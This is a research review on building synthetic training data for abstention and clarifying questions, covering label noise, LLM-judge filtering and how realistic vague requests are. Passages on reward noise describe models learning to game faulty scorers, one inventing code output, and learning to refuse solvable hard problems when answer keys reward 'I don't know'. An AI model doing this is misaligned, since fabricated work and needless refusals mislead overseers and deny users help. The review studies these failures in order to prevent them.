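Even a correctly labelled problem can contain a clue that gives away its label. TreeCut's answerable problems have as many price statements as foods, while its unanswerable ones always have one fewer price statement than foods. A model trained on these problems could learn to tell them apart by comparing the two counts, without working out any prices.

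*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) uses search to guarantee that exactly one missing fact is enough to solve each problem. Its logic puzzles give rules such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and ask whether Alice has some other property. A program works backwards from the question to find the sets of facts that would make the answer yes and those that would make it no. It then looks for a single fact that would settle the answer either way, and withholds it. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved at least one completed version of each of the 1,150 puzzles, but picked the right question to ask for only 37.4% of them.

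Search can also identify details that are missing but not needed. In QuestBench's planning problems, a model must find the shortest way to rearrange blocks when it knows only part of their starting arrangement. Sometimes the shortest plan is the same for every arrangement that fits the known facts. The right choice is then "No questions needed", even though the model doesn't know where every block is.

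The labels of ordinary word problems are harder to guarantee, because people have to translate the problems into equations first. Li and colleagues had annotators solve each problem before translating it, and discarded problems that were ambiguous or on which an annotator's answer differed from the original. Three annotators then wrote equations for each remaining problem, and a program checked that these gave the right answer.

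After the program withheld a value from the equations, annotators deleted the corresponding words from the problem by hand. The program's guarantee covers the equations but not this manual edit. The model o1-preview chose the right question for 98% of the problems written as equations and 91% of those written in words. Li and colleagues suggest that the model did better on equations because they are easier to search, but mistakes in the manual edit could also account for some of the difference.

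Requests to `book_table` would have the same problem. A program can confirm that party size is a required parameter, but it can't prove that "my family is visiting" leaves it unspecified. Discarding every ambiguous request would make the answer keys more reliable, but would also remove many of the requests an assistant most needs to practise on.

A partial guarantee may be possible for requests labelled unanswerable. If the tools run in a simulated system, as BFCL's do, a program could try every short sequence of calls and check whether any produces the result the user wants. This would show that the request to move a table reservation to 15 March can be met, because booking the new date and cancelling the old one takes only two calls.

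## What does label noise do, and can another model catch it?

The damage from wrong labels depends on which examples are mislabelled as well as how many. If the errors are random, the correct labels usually outweigh them. If they fall mostly on one kind of request, a model can learn them as a rule, such as refusing any problem that looks hard. Developers often have a second language model check the examples before training, but it may miss errors because it makes the same mistakes as the model that generated them.

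### Scattered errors and clustered errors

Suppose that a fraction ε of complete booking requests wrongly have the answer key "ask for the party size", and that nothing distinguishes them from the rest. If the model considers only two replies and gives the tool call a probability *q*, the average loss in supervised fine-tuning is

−(1 − ε) log *q* − ε log(1 − *q*)

This is lowest when *q* = 1 − ε. With 13% errors, the model gives the tool call a probability of 87%, so the call is still its most likely reply.

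Suppose the errors are all on requests like "Book the Anchor for me and my wife", because the generator fails to infer that this means two people. Among those requests ε is close to 1, even if they are a small part of the dataset. A model trained on this data learns to ask for the number of people even when the request already implies it.

In reinforcement learning, the software scores every attempt at a problem against the same key. If a solvable problem has the key "I don't know", training rewards refusals and gives nothing for the correct solution each time the problem comes up. Suppose that a share η of the solvable problems of some type have this wrong key, and that the model can solve a fraction *p* of that type. With Song and colleagues' reward, the earlier condition for refusing applies, with η in place of *u*:

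η > *p*/(1 + *p*)

Refusing therefore pays at a much lower error rate on hard problems than on easy ones.

Song and colleagues' data may have contained roughly 520 faulty problems out of 40,000. If all of these were solvable and spread evenly, they would make up 1.4% of the solvable problems, and refusing would be worthwhile on almost none of them. But if they were all among 4,000 problems the model could recognise as hard, 13% of that group would have the wrong key. Refusing the whole group would then score better than attempting it, unless the model could solve more than about 15% of it.

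There is reason to expect some clustering of label errors among hard problems. Song and colleagues' generator checked its changes by trying to solve the altered problems, so a problem that was still solvable but too hard for the generator would be wrongly labelled unsolvable. Premise masking has the same weakness because it also relies on a model's judgement.

### What happens when researchers vary the error rate

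No published study appears to have varied the rate of wrong labels in training data for abstention or clarification. A related paper, *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025), reports that a model's detection of unsolvable problems fell from 34.6% to 4.1% when its training data contained no such problems, but this tests the mix of problems, not errors in their labels. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) traces abstention to individual fine-tuning examples and compares the effects of deleting, upweighting and rewriting them. It calls the influence of training data on abstention underexplored.

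The controlled evidence on error rates comes mostly from reinforcement learning in mathematics and coding. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of wrong rewards. Let ρ⁺ be the probability that a wrong reply earns the reward, and ρ⁻ the probability that a right reply doesn't. If these errors are random, the average difference in reward between right and wrong replies shrinks from 1 to

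*J* = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

If both error rates are 20%, *J* (1 minus the sum of the two rates) is 0.6, and the model still learns, but from a weaker signal. At *J* = 0 it learns nothing, and below 0 wrong replies get more reward on average than correct ones.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested this by randomly flipping the results of software tests while Qwen2.5-3B trained on about 10,000 coding problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model scored 20.8% with correct rewards. At *J* = 0.3, it scored 16.0% when most errors were missed rewards and 14.6% when most were undeserved rewards. They also report that in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), flipping the rewards for whole groups of attempts at rates of up to 15% lowered the score by at most 2 points.

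Unlike a random flip, a wrong answer key always rewards the same wrong reply. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced a share of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the answers wrong, most models did nearly as well as with clean data. At 50%, Llama models got worse on mathematics and science, and Qwen got worse on graph puzzles. Qwen tolerated 70% wrong answers on mathematics and science, where its earlier training was stronger.

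Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with a similar kind of error. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with wrong answers the model itself had produced. Accuracy fell by 1.5% with 10% of the answers wrong and by 9.8% with all of them wrong, and they found no safe level of noise. An earlier study had reported much less harm, but at least 16% of its supposedly wrong answers were correct.

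Gupta and Joshi attribute the disagreement in this field to the type of error, since randomly flipped labels do less harm than wrong answers a model already tends to give. That can't be the whole explanation, because Rahman and colleagues also used the model's own mistakes. The two papers may disagree partly because they judge harm differently, since a 1.5% loss would still look "close" to clean training on a graph.

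Zhu and Kang also tested errors that people had made. They corrected 372 of 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. This is good evidence that such errors reduce accuracy, but the error rate was 62%, far above most estimates for abstention data.

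Wrong keys in abstention data probably resemble Zhu and Kang's wrong answers more than random flips. Their model earned 149% more reward on the wrong answers than on correct ones, because it already tended to give them. Models can also easily produce "I don't know" and "How many people?", so a key that wrongly marks one of these replies as correct would often reward the model for giving it.

### Errors that a model can exploit

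In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) show how much the pattern of errors can matter. They trained models on long decimal sums, for which a program can always compute the correct answer, and added specific faults to the scoring. The table shows the results for OLMo3-7B, with the final scores Gupta and Joshi report.

| Fault in the scoring | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% correct |
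| Moderate random errors | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Correct answers in a common format earn nothing | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Any reply with the word "Certainly" earns the reward | Stuck at 64.3% |
| Any reply with the word "python" earns the reward | Collapse to 0.6% |

The two words had different effects because the model still worked through the sum in replies that opened with "Certainly", but in the "python" replies it wrote code and made up the code's output.

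The initial error rate didn't predict the damage either. One faulty scorer accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one. Another accepted wrong answers on only one side, so it made fewer mistakes at the start, but training with it produced a worse model.

Like "python", "I don't know" lets the model skip the work of solving a solvable problem. But wrong answer keys reward "I don't know" only on the mislabelled problems, and Gupta and Joshi note that the model didn't exploit a trigger word that worked only half the time. Scattered wrong keys may therefore do little harm. They become more dangerous if the model can recognise the problems on which refusing is rewarded.

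Better training algorithms don't seem to solve the problem. Zhu and Kang tested five on data with half the answers wrong, and all scored 3.1% to 7.3% below ordinary training on clean data. The remaining option is to find and remove the wrong labels.

### How many errors can a judge remove?

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 synthetic examples, 130 have the wrong answer key. An LLM judge reads every example and discards those it marks as wrong, including 10% of the examples whose answer key is correct.

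| | Judge catches 70% of the errors | Judge catches 30% of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong examples left | 39 | 91 |
| Good examples left | 783 | 783 |
| Share wrong after filtering | 4.7% | 10.4% |
| Good examples among those discarded | 87 of 178 | 87 of 126 |

In general, if the judge discards a fraction *c* of the wrong examples and *d* of the good ones, the error rate falls from ε to

ε(1 − *c*) / [ε(1 − *c*) + (1 − ε)(1 − *d*)]

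The judge in the right-hand column might share the generator's blind spots. It removes 126 examples, over two thirds of them good, and the error rate hardly changes. If *c* and *d* were equal, filtering would shrink the dataset without changing the error rate.

The good examples that a judge discards may also be the most useful. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which a model checked solutions without knowing the right answer. The model rejected 49.0% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems, but 0.6% of correct solutions to the easiest quarter. A filter with that bias could remove the near misses and keep the obvious mismatches, from which models learn little.

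*AutoRefine* (2026) tested how well a strong model finds wrong labels in a different task, judging software changes. It flipped 25% of the labels at random and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to set aside the doubtful ones. On 185 code changes, this lowered the share of wrong labels only from 24.9% to 20.4%. The model set aside 13 of the 24 good changes mislabelled as bad, but accepted 19 of the 22 bad changes mislabelled as good. It had instructions to favour keeping good changes, so a different prompt might shift that balance.

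On a second set, the error rate fell from 25.2% to 14.0%, but the model set aside 20 of the 27 real failures along with 19 of the 21 good changes mislabelled as failures. Discarding every failure label would have worked equally well. A filter for abstention data could lower the error rate in the same way, by discarding most of the refusals that the data is meant to teach.

Model judges do somewhat better when they grade a reply against clear criteria. Peng and colleagues had three models judge whether 150 replies to unanswerable requests were acceptable, and the models matched the human labels 81% to 84% of the time. The three human labellers agreed with one another about as well. But grading a reply is easier than checking an answer key, because the judge already knows which category the request belongs to.

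### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A judge is most useful if its mistakes are independent of the generator's. *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that they often aren't. In the study, 13 models from four families wrote 8,840 multiple-choice questions about concepts that don't exist, such as the "Peterson interaction" in physics, and marked one option in each as correct. Other models then tried to answer the questions.

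No answer could be right in any ordinary sense, so models should have matched the marked option only 25% of the time, by chance. When they answered, they matched it 54% of the time. The rate was usually higher when the writer and the answerer came from the same model family. When the writer had first invented a paragraph about the concept, without the answerer seeing it, the average rose to 86% and the same-family advantage largely disappeared.

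Clues in the questions partly explain the high scores. For example, the marked option was often the longest. But always choosing the longest would not have produced such high scores, and the researchers themselves chose the marked option on only 35% of the direct questions and 55% of those based on a paragraph.

If two models fill in missing information in the same way, one may not detect what the other has made up. If a generator treats "my parents and brother are visiting" as leaving the party size open, a judge that does the same will approve the label "ask". Zhou and colleagues tested invented facts rather than answer keys, and their models date from 2024 or earlier. Their results show that models aren't independent, but not how many label errors a judge would miss.

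They also found that models recognised fictional concepts more often when asked directly whether the concepts were real than when asked a question about them. A judge might likewise do better if asked "Can you work out the party size from this conversation?" than if asked whether the whole example is good.

Using several judges helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. If *k* judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth about

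*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.2. More judges of the same kind could never raise it above about 2.6.

Choosing judges from different companies doesn't reliably prevent shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same developer, but also if both were accurate overall. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim compared judges on choosing the better of two replies. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

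Adding weaker models can make a panel's judgements more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six leading ones, the panel went from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three leading models above reached 93.3% by themselves.

### What other checks can detect

Other checks use different evidence, so they can find some errors that a single judge would miss. The table compares them, using the restaurant assistant as an example.

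| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tool call | A call with no date, or with a party size of "some" | A made-up party size of two |
| Solve the request several times | A "missing" party size that every attempt correctly works out | A solvable problem that is too hard for the model |
| Compare several guesses at what is missing | A key that says "ask for the date" when the party size is missing | A gap that the model considers unimportant |
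| Use judges from several families | One model's unusual mistakes | Mistakes they all make |
| Have people review disagreements | Disputed labels | Wrong labels on which every model agrees |

Running the tool call proves only that the software accepts it. DiaFORGE's programs can also compare the arguments with prepared values, but neither check shows whether the assistant needed to ask a question first. Even in coding, where tests are supposed to settle correctness, flawed tests reward some bad programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that close to half of the reward leaked by such tests went to genuinely wrong code. Crouse and colleagues have no working tools and use a language model to make up the results, so an impossible call could still appear to succeed.

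**Solving a request repeatedly** is more useful when the generator has stored the value it deleted. Suppose that value is a party size of four. If a model reads the incomplete request ten times and always fills in four, the conversation probably still reveals the number, but if it always fills in two, it may just be guessing out of habit. Agreement alone can't distinguish these cases, and it is a poor guide to correctness on hard problems. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the most common answer was wrong for 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of AIME 2024 problems.

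When a problem is solvable but very hard, a model's attempts may produce different answers, just as they would if a fact were missing. This check is therefore weakest on very hard problems, where wrong answer keys may do the most harm.

**Comparing guesses at what is missing** tests the reason for a label as well as the label itself. In *Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, 2025), a small Llama model reads a question and a text five times, each time writing down what information is lacking. A program picks the guess closest in meaning to the others. GPT-4o then searches the text for that information, and if it finds it, the method classifies the text as sufficient.

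The second step is needed because the first can give different results for the same question on different runs. One example asks how much Metallica earned from a 2004 tour. The text says the band's earnings that year rose to $43.1 million thanks to the tour. In one run the model accepted that figure, and in another it rejected it because the band might have had other income.

The method did better than two simpler prompts on nine of the eleven datasets listed. On questions about BBC articles, it was right 78.8% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the better of the two. But on SQuAD 2.0 it scored 69.5%, while the simplest prompt scored 82.9%. On FaithEval, where the text always lacks the answer, it scored 57.6%, wrongly judging the other 42% of texts sufficient. Jain and Garimella let GPT-4o accept paraphrases and reasonable inferences as evidence, which may have made it too lenient for these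 questions.

Tool-calling data would allow a stricter version, because the generator has a record of which parameter it removed. A program could compare the model's guesses with that record and flag any example where they differ. Nobody appears to have tested this as a filter for answer keys.

**Human review of disagreements** can find many errors, but it may require a lot of reading. In Kohli's main test, the majority vote was wrong on 280 of 1,000 items. All nine models agreed on 319 items, about 29 of which were wrong. If people had reviewed the other 681 and always judged correctly, they would have found about 251 of the 280 errors. They would have missed the 29 or so on which all the models agreed, so some unanimous examples need checking too.

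Zhu and Kang's cleaning procedure combines several of these checks. They first read 20 supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were correct. GPT-5 Pro then listed the valid answers to each problem, a program looked for matches, and a GPT-5 judge looked for equivalent answers the program had missed. Zhu and Kang read 100 of the judge's decisions, added the mistakes they found to its prompt, and checked a fresh sample. The last sample of 100 had no errors, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence.

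## Do synthetic requests resemble what people actually leave out?

A synthetic request can have the right label and no giveaway wording but still be unlike anything a person would type. Judging by logs from several companies, people often leave details out, but the companies publish little about which ones, so makers of training data mostly have to guess.

### How often people leave something out

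Hathidara and colleagues report figures from SAP's live systems, where an assistant calls business tools for areas such as finance, customer support and supply chains. About 71% of these tools have required parameters, and 76% to 81% of calls to those tools are missing at least one value.

Not all of these calls need a question, since some values may be available from the earlier conversation or another tool. The paper doesn't explain how SAP counted the calls. Business tools also tend to require identifiers that few people would type unprompted, such as the node ID in DiaFORGE's transport example, so the rate for a tool like `book_table` could be much lower.

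Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, analysed 5,000 real queries to a commercial general-purpose chatbot and found that over half lacked critical information. They don't describe how they decided this, and a chatbot has no tool specification that lists the required details. For example, someone who asks for a laptop recommendation without naming a budget has left out something useful, but the chatbot could still suggest laptops at several prices.

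Two other sets of logs show that requests tend to be short. In *HammerBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a test for mobile assistants built by the phone maker Oppo, 76% of the logged queries had fewer than 10 tokens (words or parts of words). *RouteNator* (Belavadi, Vatsa and colleagues, 2025) reports a median length of four words and an average of seven for 2,500 real search requests to Adobe's design tools. A four-word request such as "Book the Anchor tonight" leaves out the party size.

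### Real queries made vague

Zhang and colleagues built a test called VagueBench from the chatbot's queries. They started with about 100,000 and kept only those that were complete and made sense on their own.

| Outcome | Share of queries |
|---|---|
| Removed: unsuitable length or unsafe content | 48.7% |
| Removed: greetings, test messages, references to an earlier conversation | 39.3% |
| Removed: too little detail | 6.1% |
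| Removed: annotation failed | 0.9% |
| Kept | 5.0% (4,930 queries) |

Two runs of the language model GLM-5 then listed the goals and details in each query, and GPT-5.4 resolved any differences between the runs. The average query had 1.36 goals and 4.63 details. Two graduate students annotated 50 of the queries in the same way. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81 and 0.83, nearly as high as their agreement with each other (0.87).

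Finally, a model rewrote each query at two levels of vagueness.

| Version | Example | Average share of information left |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Summarise this article in five bullet points, with a focus on the economic implications | 100% |
| Goal removed | "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications" | 77.0% |
| Goal and most details removed | "Help me work on this article" | 18.7% |

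The students also judged whether 100 of the vague queries, 50 at each level, called for a clarifying question. They said yes for at least 96% of the queries with only the goal removed and for all of the vaguer ones. But they saw the complete query beside each vague one. A reader who saw only the second row of the table would probably write a summary without asking, because five bullet points about an article suggest a summary. The deleted goal may be as easy to infer as the party size is from "my parents and brother".

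Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on 250 of the queries at both levels. None asked a question first in more than 11% of cases. GPT-5.4 did so for 1.6% of queries with the goal removed and 10.8% of the vaguer ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 8.8% and 8.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 2.4% and 3.6%. The four open-weight models ranged from 0.8% to 3.6%.

These rates exclude replies that answer and then end with a question. For "Palo Alto Japanese food", another of the vague queries, a short list of restaurants followed by a question about price could be at least as helpful as the question alone. The results therefore show that models seldom ask before answering, which isn't always a fault.

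### How DialogGRPO rewards questions

Zhang and colleagues used the other 4,680 queries for training. Their method, DialogGRPO, works out in advance how useful different questions would be, so the training itself doesn't need a simulated user. It has four steps:

1. GLM-5.1, which can see the hidden information, writes several questions that an assistant could ask about a vague query.
2. A simulated user answers each one, revealing a goal or detail only if the question asks about it.
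3. The process repeats from each new point in the conversation. If two conversations have uncovered the same information, the program merges them.
4. The program scores every question.

The score of a question that uncovers *n* pieces of hidden information is

*R* = *Q* + α min(*n*, *n*ₘₐₓ)

where α and *n*ₘₐₓ are constants. *Q* is the average result of the conversations that could follow. Each result is a measure of how well the final answer matches the user's complete request, minus a small penalty for every question along the way. A question that uncovers nothing gets the average *Q* at that point, minus the same penalty.

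The program then compares each question with the alternatives at the same point. If μ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of their scores, the question's advantage is

*A* = (*R* − μ) / *s*

During training, the question has a weight of exp(*A*/β), where β is another constant. For "Book the Anchor", the question "What date, and how many people?" would normally weigh more than "What date?", and both would weigh more than "Have you been there before?".

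Zhang and colleagues' method, which they call reinforcement learning, is close to supervised fine-tuning on questions written by GLM-5.1, with more weight on the better ones. The weights are always positive, so the model only learns to imitate poor questions less, whereas DPO would directly train it to avoid them.

The table shows how often versions of Qwen3.5-27B asked a question first.

| Version | Goal removed | Goal and most details removed | Complete |
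|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Instruction that it may ask questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts, a method that plans questions without training | 58.8% | 62.4% | 56.4% |
| Fine-tuned on the best conversations | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

Zhang and colleagues take the effect of the instruction as evidence that the original model could already recognise missing information. But the instruction made the model ask more questions without making it much better at deciding when to ask them. It asked about complete queries nearly as often as vague ones, so if half of all queries were complete, nearly half of its questions would be needless.

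Both trained versions learned to distinguish these vague queries from complete ones. DialogGRPO asked few questions when queries were complete, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its comparison of alternative questions. But ordinary fine-tuning led to almost as few, so most of the effect probably comes from the training data.

DialogGRPO also improved the questions a little. On the vaguest queries, each question uncovered an average of 0.87 pieces of missing information, compared with 0.80 after ordinary fine-tuning. These queries typically lack about five pieces, so recovering them all would take five or six questions. The simulated user answers every relevant question, but a real user might not, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their gains are likely an upper bound.

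### Does the skill carry over to natural ambiguity?

VagueBench took complete queries from real people and made them vague artificially. Its filter rejected queries that were already vague, and the filter's instructions give "Tesla", "Shanghai restaurants" and "Help me write an email" as examples to reject. The filter removed about 6,100 queries for having too little detail and kept 4,930. The removed queries were about half of those that had passed the earlier filters, which fits the finding that over half of real queries lack critical information.

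Zhang and colleagues do not report checking whether their rewritten queries resemble the rejected ones in length, wording and missing details, or whether the trained model asks sensible questions about the rejected queries. Both checks would have been useful.

The label may be predictable from length, as with other deleted details. The vaguest queries are usually 5 to 10 tokens long, but many real requests, such as "Weather in London tomorrow", are just as short and still complete.

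The trained models did much worse on AmbigQA, a dataset of real search questions, many of which have more than one valid answer. For example, "Who won the World Cup?" could be about the men's or the women's tournament. These questions were ambiguous as people wrote them, without anyone deleting details.

| Model | Ambiguous questions on which it asked, before training | After DialogGRPO |
|---|---|---|
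| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.1% | 16.3% |
| Gemma3-27B | 1.1% | 34.4% |

Both models improved, but they still answered most of the ambiguous queries without asking for clarification. Their F1 scores, 26.3% and 44.7%, imply that roughly two thirds of their clarifying questions were about ambiguous queries. If half the queries in the dataset were ambiguous, that share would be one half for a model that asked at random, so the models were only moderately selective.

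AmbigQA requires a model to know that a question has several answers, whereas VagueBench requires it to notice that the user hasn't said enough, so AmbigQA isn't a pure test of natural vagueness. A model can also handle an ambiguous factual question by giving more than one answer, which this measure counts as a failure to ask.

A second outside test, MultiWOZ, is closer to the restaurant assistant because it includes conversations about booking restaurants and hotels. Qwen's task completion rate rose from 11.4% to 24.7%, and Gemma's from 15.1% to 17.8%. GPT-5.4 completed 39.9% of tasks without this training. Completing a booking takes more than asking the right questions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better questions. VagueBench provides little evidence about such requests, because only 1.5% of its queries ask the assistant to carry out a task.

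### The same dollars, cities and names

A generator that writes requests from scratch tends to repeat itself. Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, repeatedly prompted a language model for values to use in tool calls, such as cities and usernames. In samples of 20, the city was New York 11 times and the TikTok username was "john_doe" 16 times. Published datasets were more varied but also repeated values. In a sample of 20 currency values from ToolACE, 11 included US dollars.

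One of their measures of variety is entropy. A program groups similar values and calculates

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of values in group *i*. The sample is then as varied as one with 2ᴴ equally common groups. The figures for currencies were:

| Source of the values | *H* | Equivalent number of equally common groups |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompting | 1.02 | 2 |
| ToolACE | 2.46 | 5.5 |
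| New method | 4.32 | 20 |

The new method reaches the maximum because it selects values by this measure. On a second measure, based on how well a file of the values compresses, it beat ToolACE on average over six kinds of value (0.55 against 0.48) but did worse on currencies (0.29 against 0.36).

To vary the wording, a language model writes up to 25 versions of each request in five rounds. An LLM judge rejects versions that don't fit the intended tool call. A program ranks the rest by how much variety they would add to the dataset, using eight measures of vocabulary, sentence structure, length and meaning. The model receives the rankings and the judge's objections before writing the next round.

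The synthetic requests are varied but not necessarily realistic. Five published requests for the same salary figure range from 10 to 42 words, and the longest comes from a city planner studying the effect of technology jobs on property prices. Someone who wants a salary figure may well type four words. Similarly, a dataset in which every currency is equally common is no closer to ordinary use than one that mostly uses dollars. Greenstein and colleagues compared their requests with other datasets but not with logs of what people type.

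The method also produces under-specified requests. It leaves out one or more required parameters, chosen at random, and has a judge check that nobody could infer them from the request. In one example, the request is about guest experiences in the reviews "for that hotel", with the hotel ID missing. People are unlikely to write "that hotel" in a first message, and few guests know a hotel's ID, so they would more naturally give its name.

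### What the extra variety did for accuracy

Greenstein and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B separately on 1,793 of their examples and on equally large samples from ToolACE and APIGen. On a set of hand-written BFCL requests, the model trained on their more varied data was right 85.2% of the time, compared with 77.8% for ToolACE and 77.1% for APIGen.

The gain came from requests that need a tool call. When none of the tools was relevant, the new model made more mistakes than the others:

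| Training data | Correct with irrelevant tools | Wrong tool calls in 240 requests |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 92.9% | 17 |
| ToolACE | 95.4% | 11 |
| APIGen | 97.5% | 6 |

For example, when asked about traffic laws in Texas, the new model called a tool for searching lawsuits. These differences are small, but they give no evidence that variety alone teaches a model when to decline. The BFCL categories in this experiment include no requests with missing parameters, so the 7.4-point gain does not measure whether the model asks for them.

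Variety may not account for the whole gain either. The new dataset also includes unsuitable tools that closely resemble the right one, which ToolACE and APIGen may do less often. Greenstein and colleagues made more varied versions of both older datasets by paraphrasing requests and swapping names, but they didn't train models on them. Doing so would have come closer to isolating the effect of variety.

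### Using logs to guide the generator

Because the logged queries were so short, Wang and colleagues had a language model write HammerBench's incomplete requests instead of deleting details to make them. The model first chose the few parameters people most often mention when using each tool, then wrote a request containing only those. If the request included anything else, the model had to write it again. After automatic and manual checks, they had 3,240 incomplete requests.

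In one example, the user asks, "Do you still have tickets for the train?" The user leaves out both stations, the date and the type of seat, so the assistant has to collect all four. Few datasets that delete one value at a time would include such a request.

This difference can make a test score misleading. Suppose a model handles 90% of booking requests with one missing detail but only 50% of those with two. On a test that always deletes one detail, it scores 90%. If 70% of real incomplete requests lack two details and the rest lack one, its success rate in use is

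0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 50% = 62%

Short requests also seem to lead models to make things up. Wang and colleagues had models write a tool call after every user message, using only the information available so far. Llama 3.1 8B included parameters it shouldn't have in 36.8% of calls after the first message and 15.2% after the last, when no information was missing. GPT-4o's rate fell only from 8.5% to 6.6%.

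The logs influenced the length of these requests and the kinds of behaviour in the dialogues, such as users changing their minds. But a language model, not the logs, determined which details people would mention. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their requests differ from real ones.

Belavadi and colleagues at Adobe matched their synthetic data to real use more directly and then tested the trained models on real requests. The models had to decide whether a user wanted to search for existing content, such as a photo or a birthday template, or generate something new. For privacy reasons, the researchers couldn't train on customers' requests, so they used overall statistics about them. A program chose among many prompts in proportions that reflected real use, so that the synthetic requests had realistic lengths and covered different types of content.

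They compared the result with two simpler datasets, one from fixed templates and one from a language model with much less control over the mix. The template requests had a median length of six words, compared with four for real requests. The simpler methods also tended to put words like "image" and "template" at the start or end of a request, a pattern that a model could learn.

Belavadi and colleagues trained a tool-calling model called Gorilla on each dataset and tested it on 460 real requests.

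| Training data | Search or generate (F1) | Correct type of content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.646 | 23.9% |
| Language model, less controlled | 0.788 | 57.4% |
| Fixed templates | 0.801 | 67.6% |
| Matched to real use | 0.844 | 65.0% |
| Matched to real use, plus templates | 0.875 | 73.7% |

Every kind of synthetic data helped with real requests, and the matched data helped most with the main decision. The combined dataset did better still, though it may also have contained more examples. This is encouraging evidence of transfer, but the task only required the model to sort requests, not to detect missing information.

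A similar method could work for missing details. A company could count how often its users omit each required parameter, and which ones they omit together, then have a generator omit them at the same rates. These totals would reveal far less about individual users than their messages do. SAP's published figure is too coarse for this because it combines every tool and parameter into a single range.
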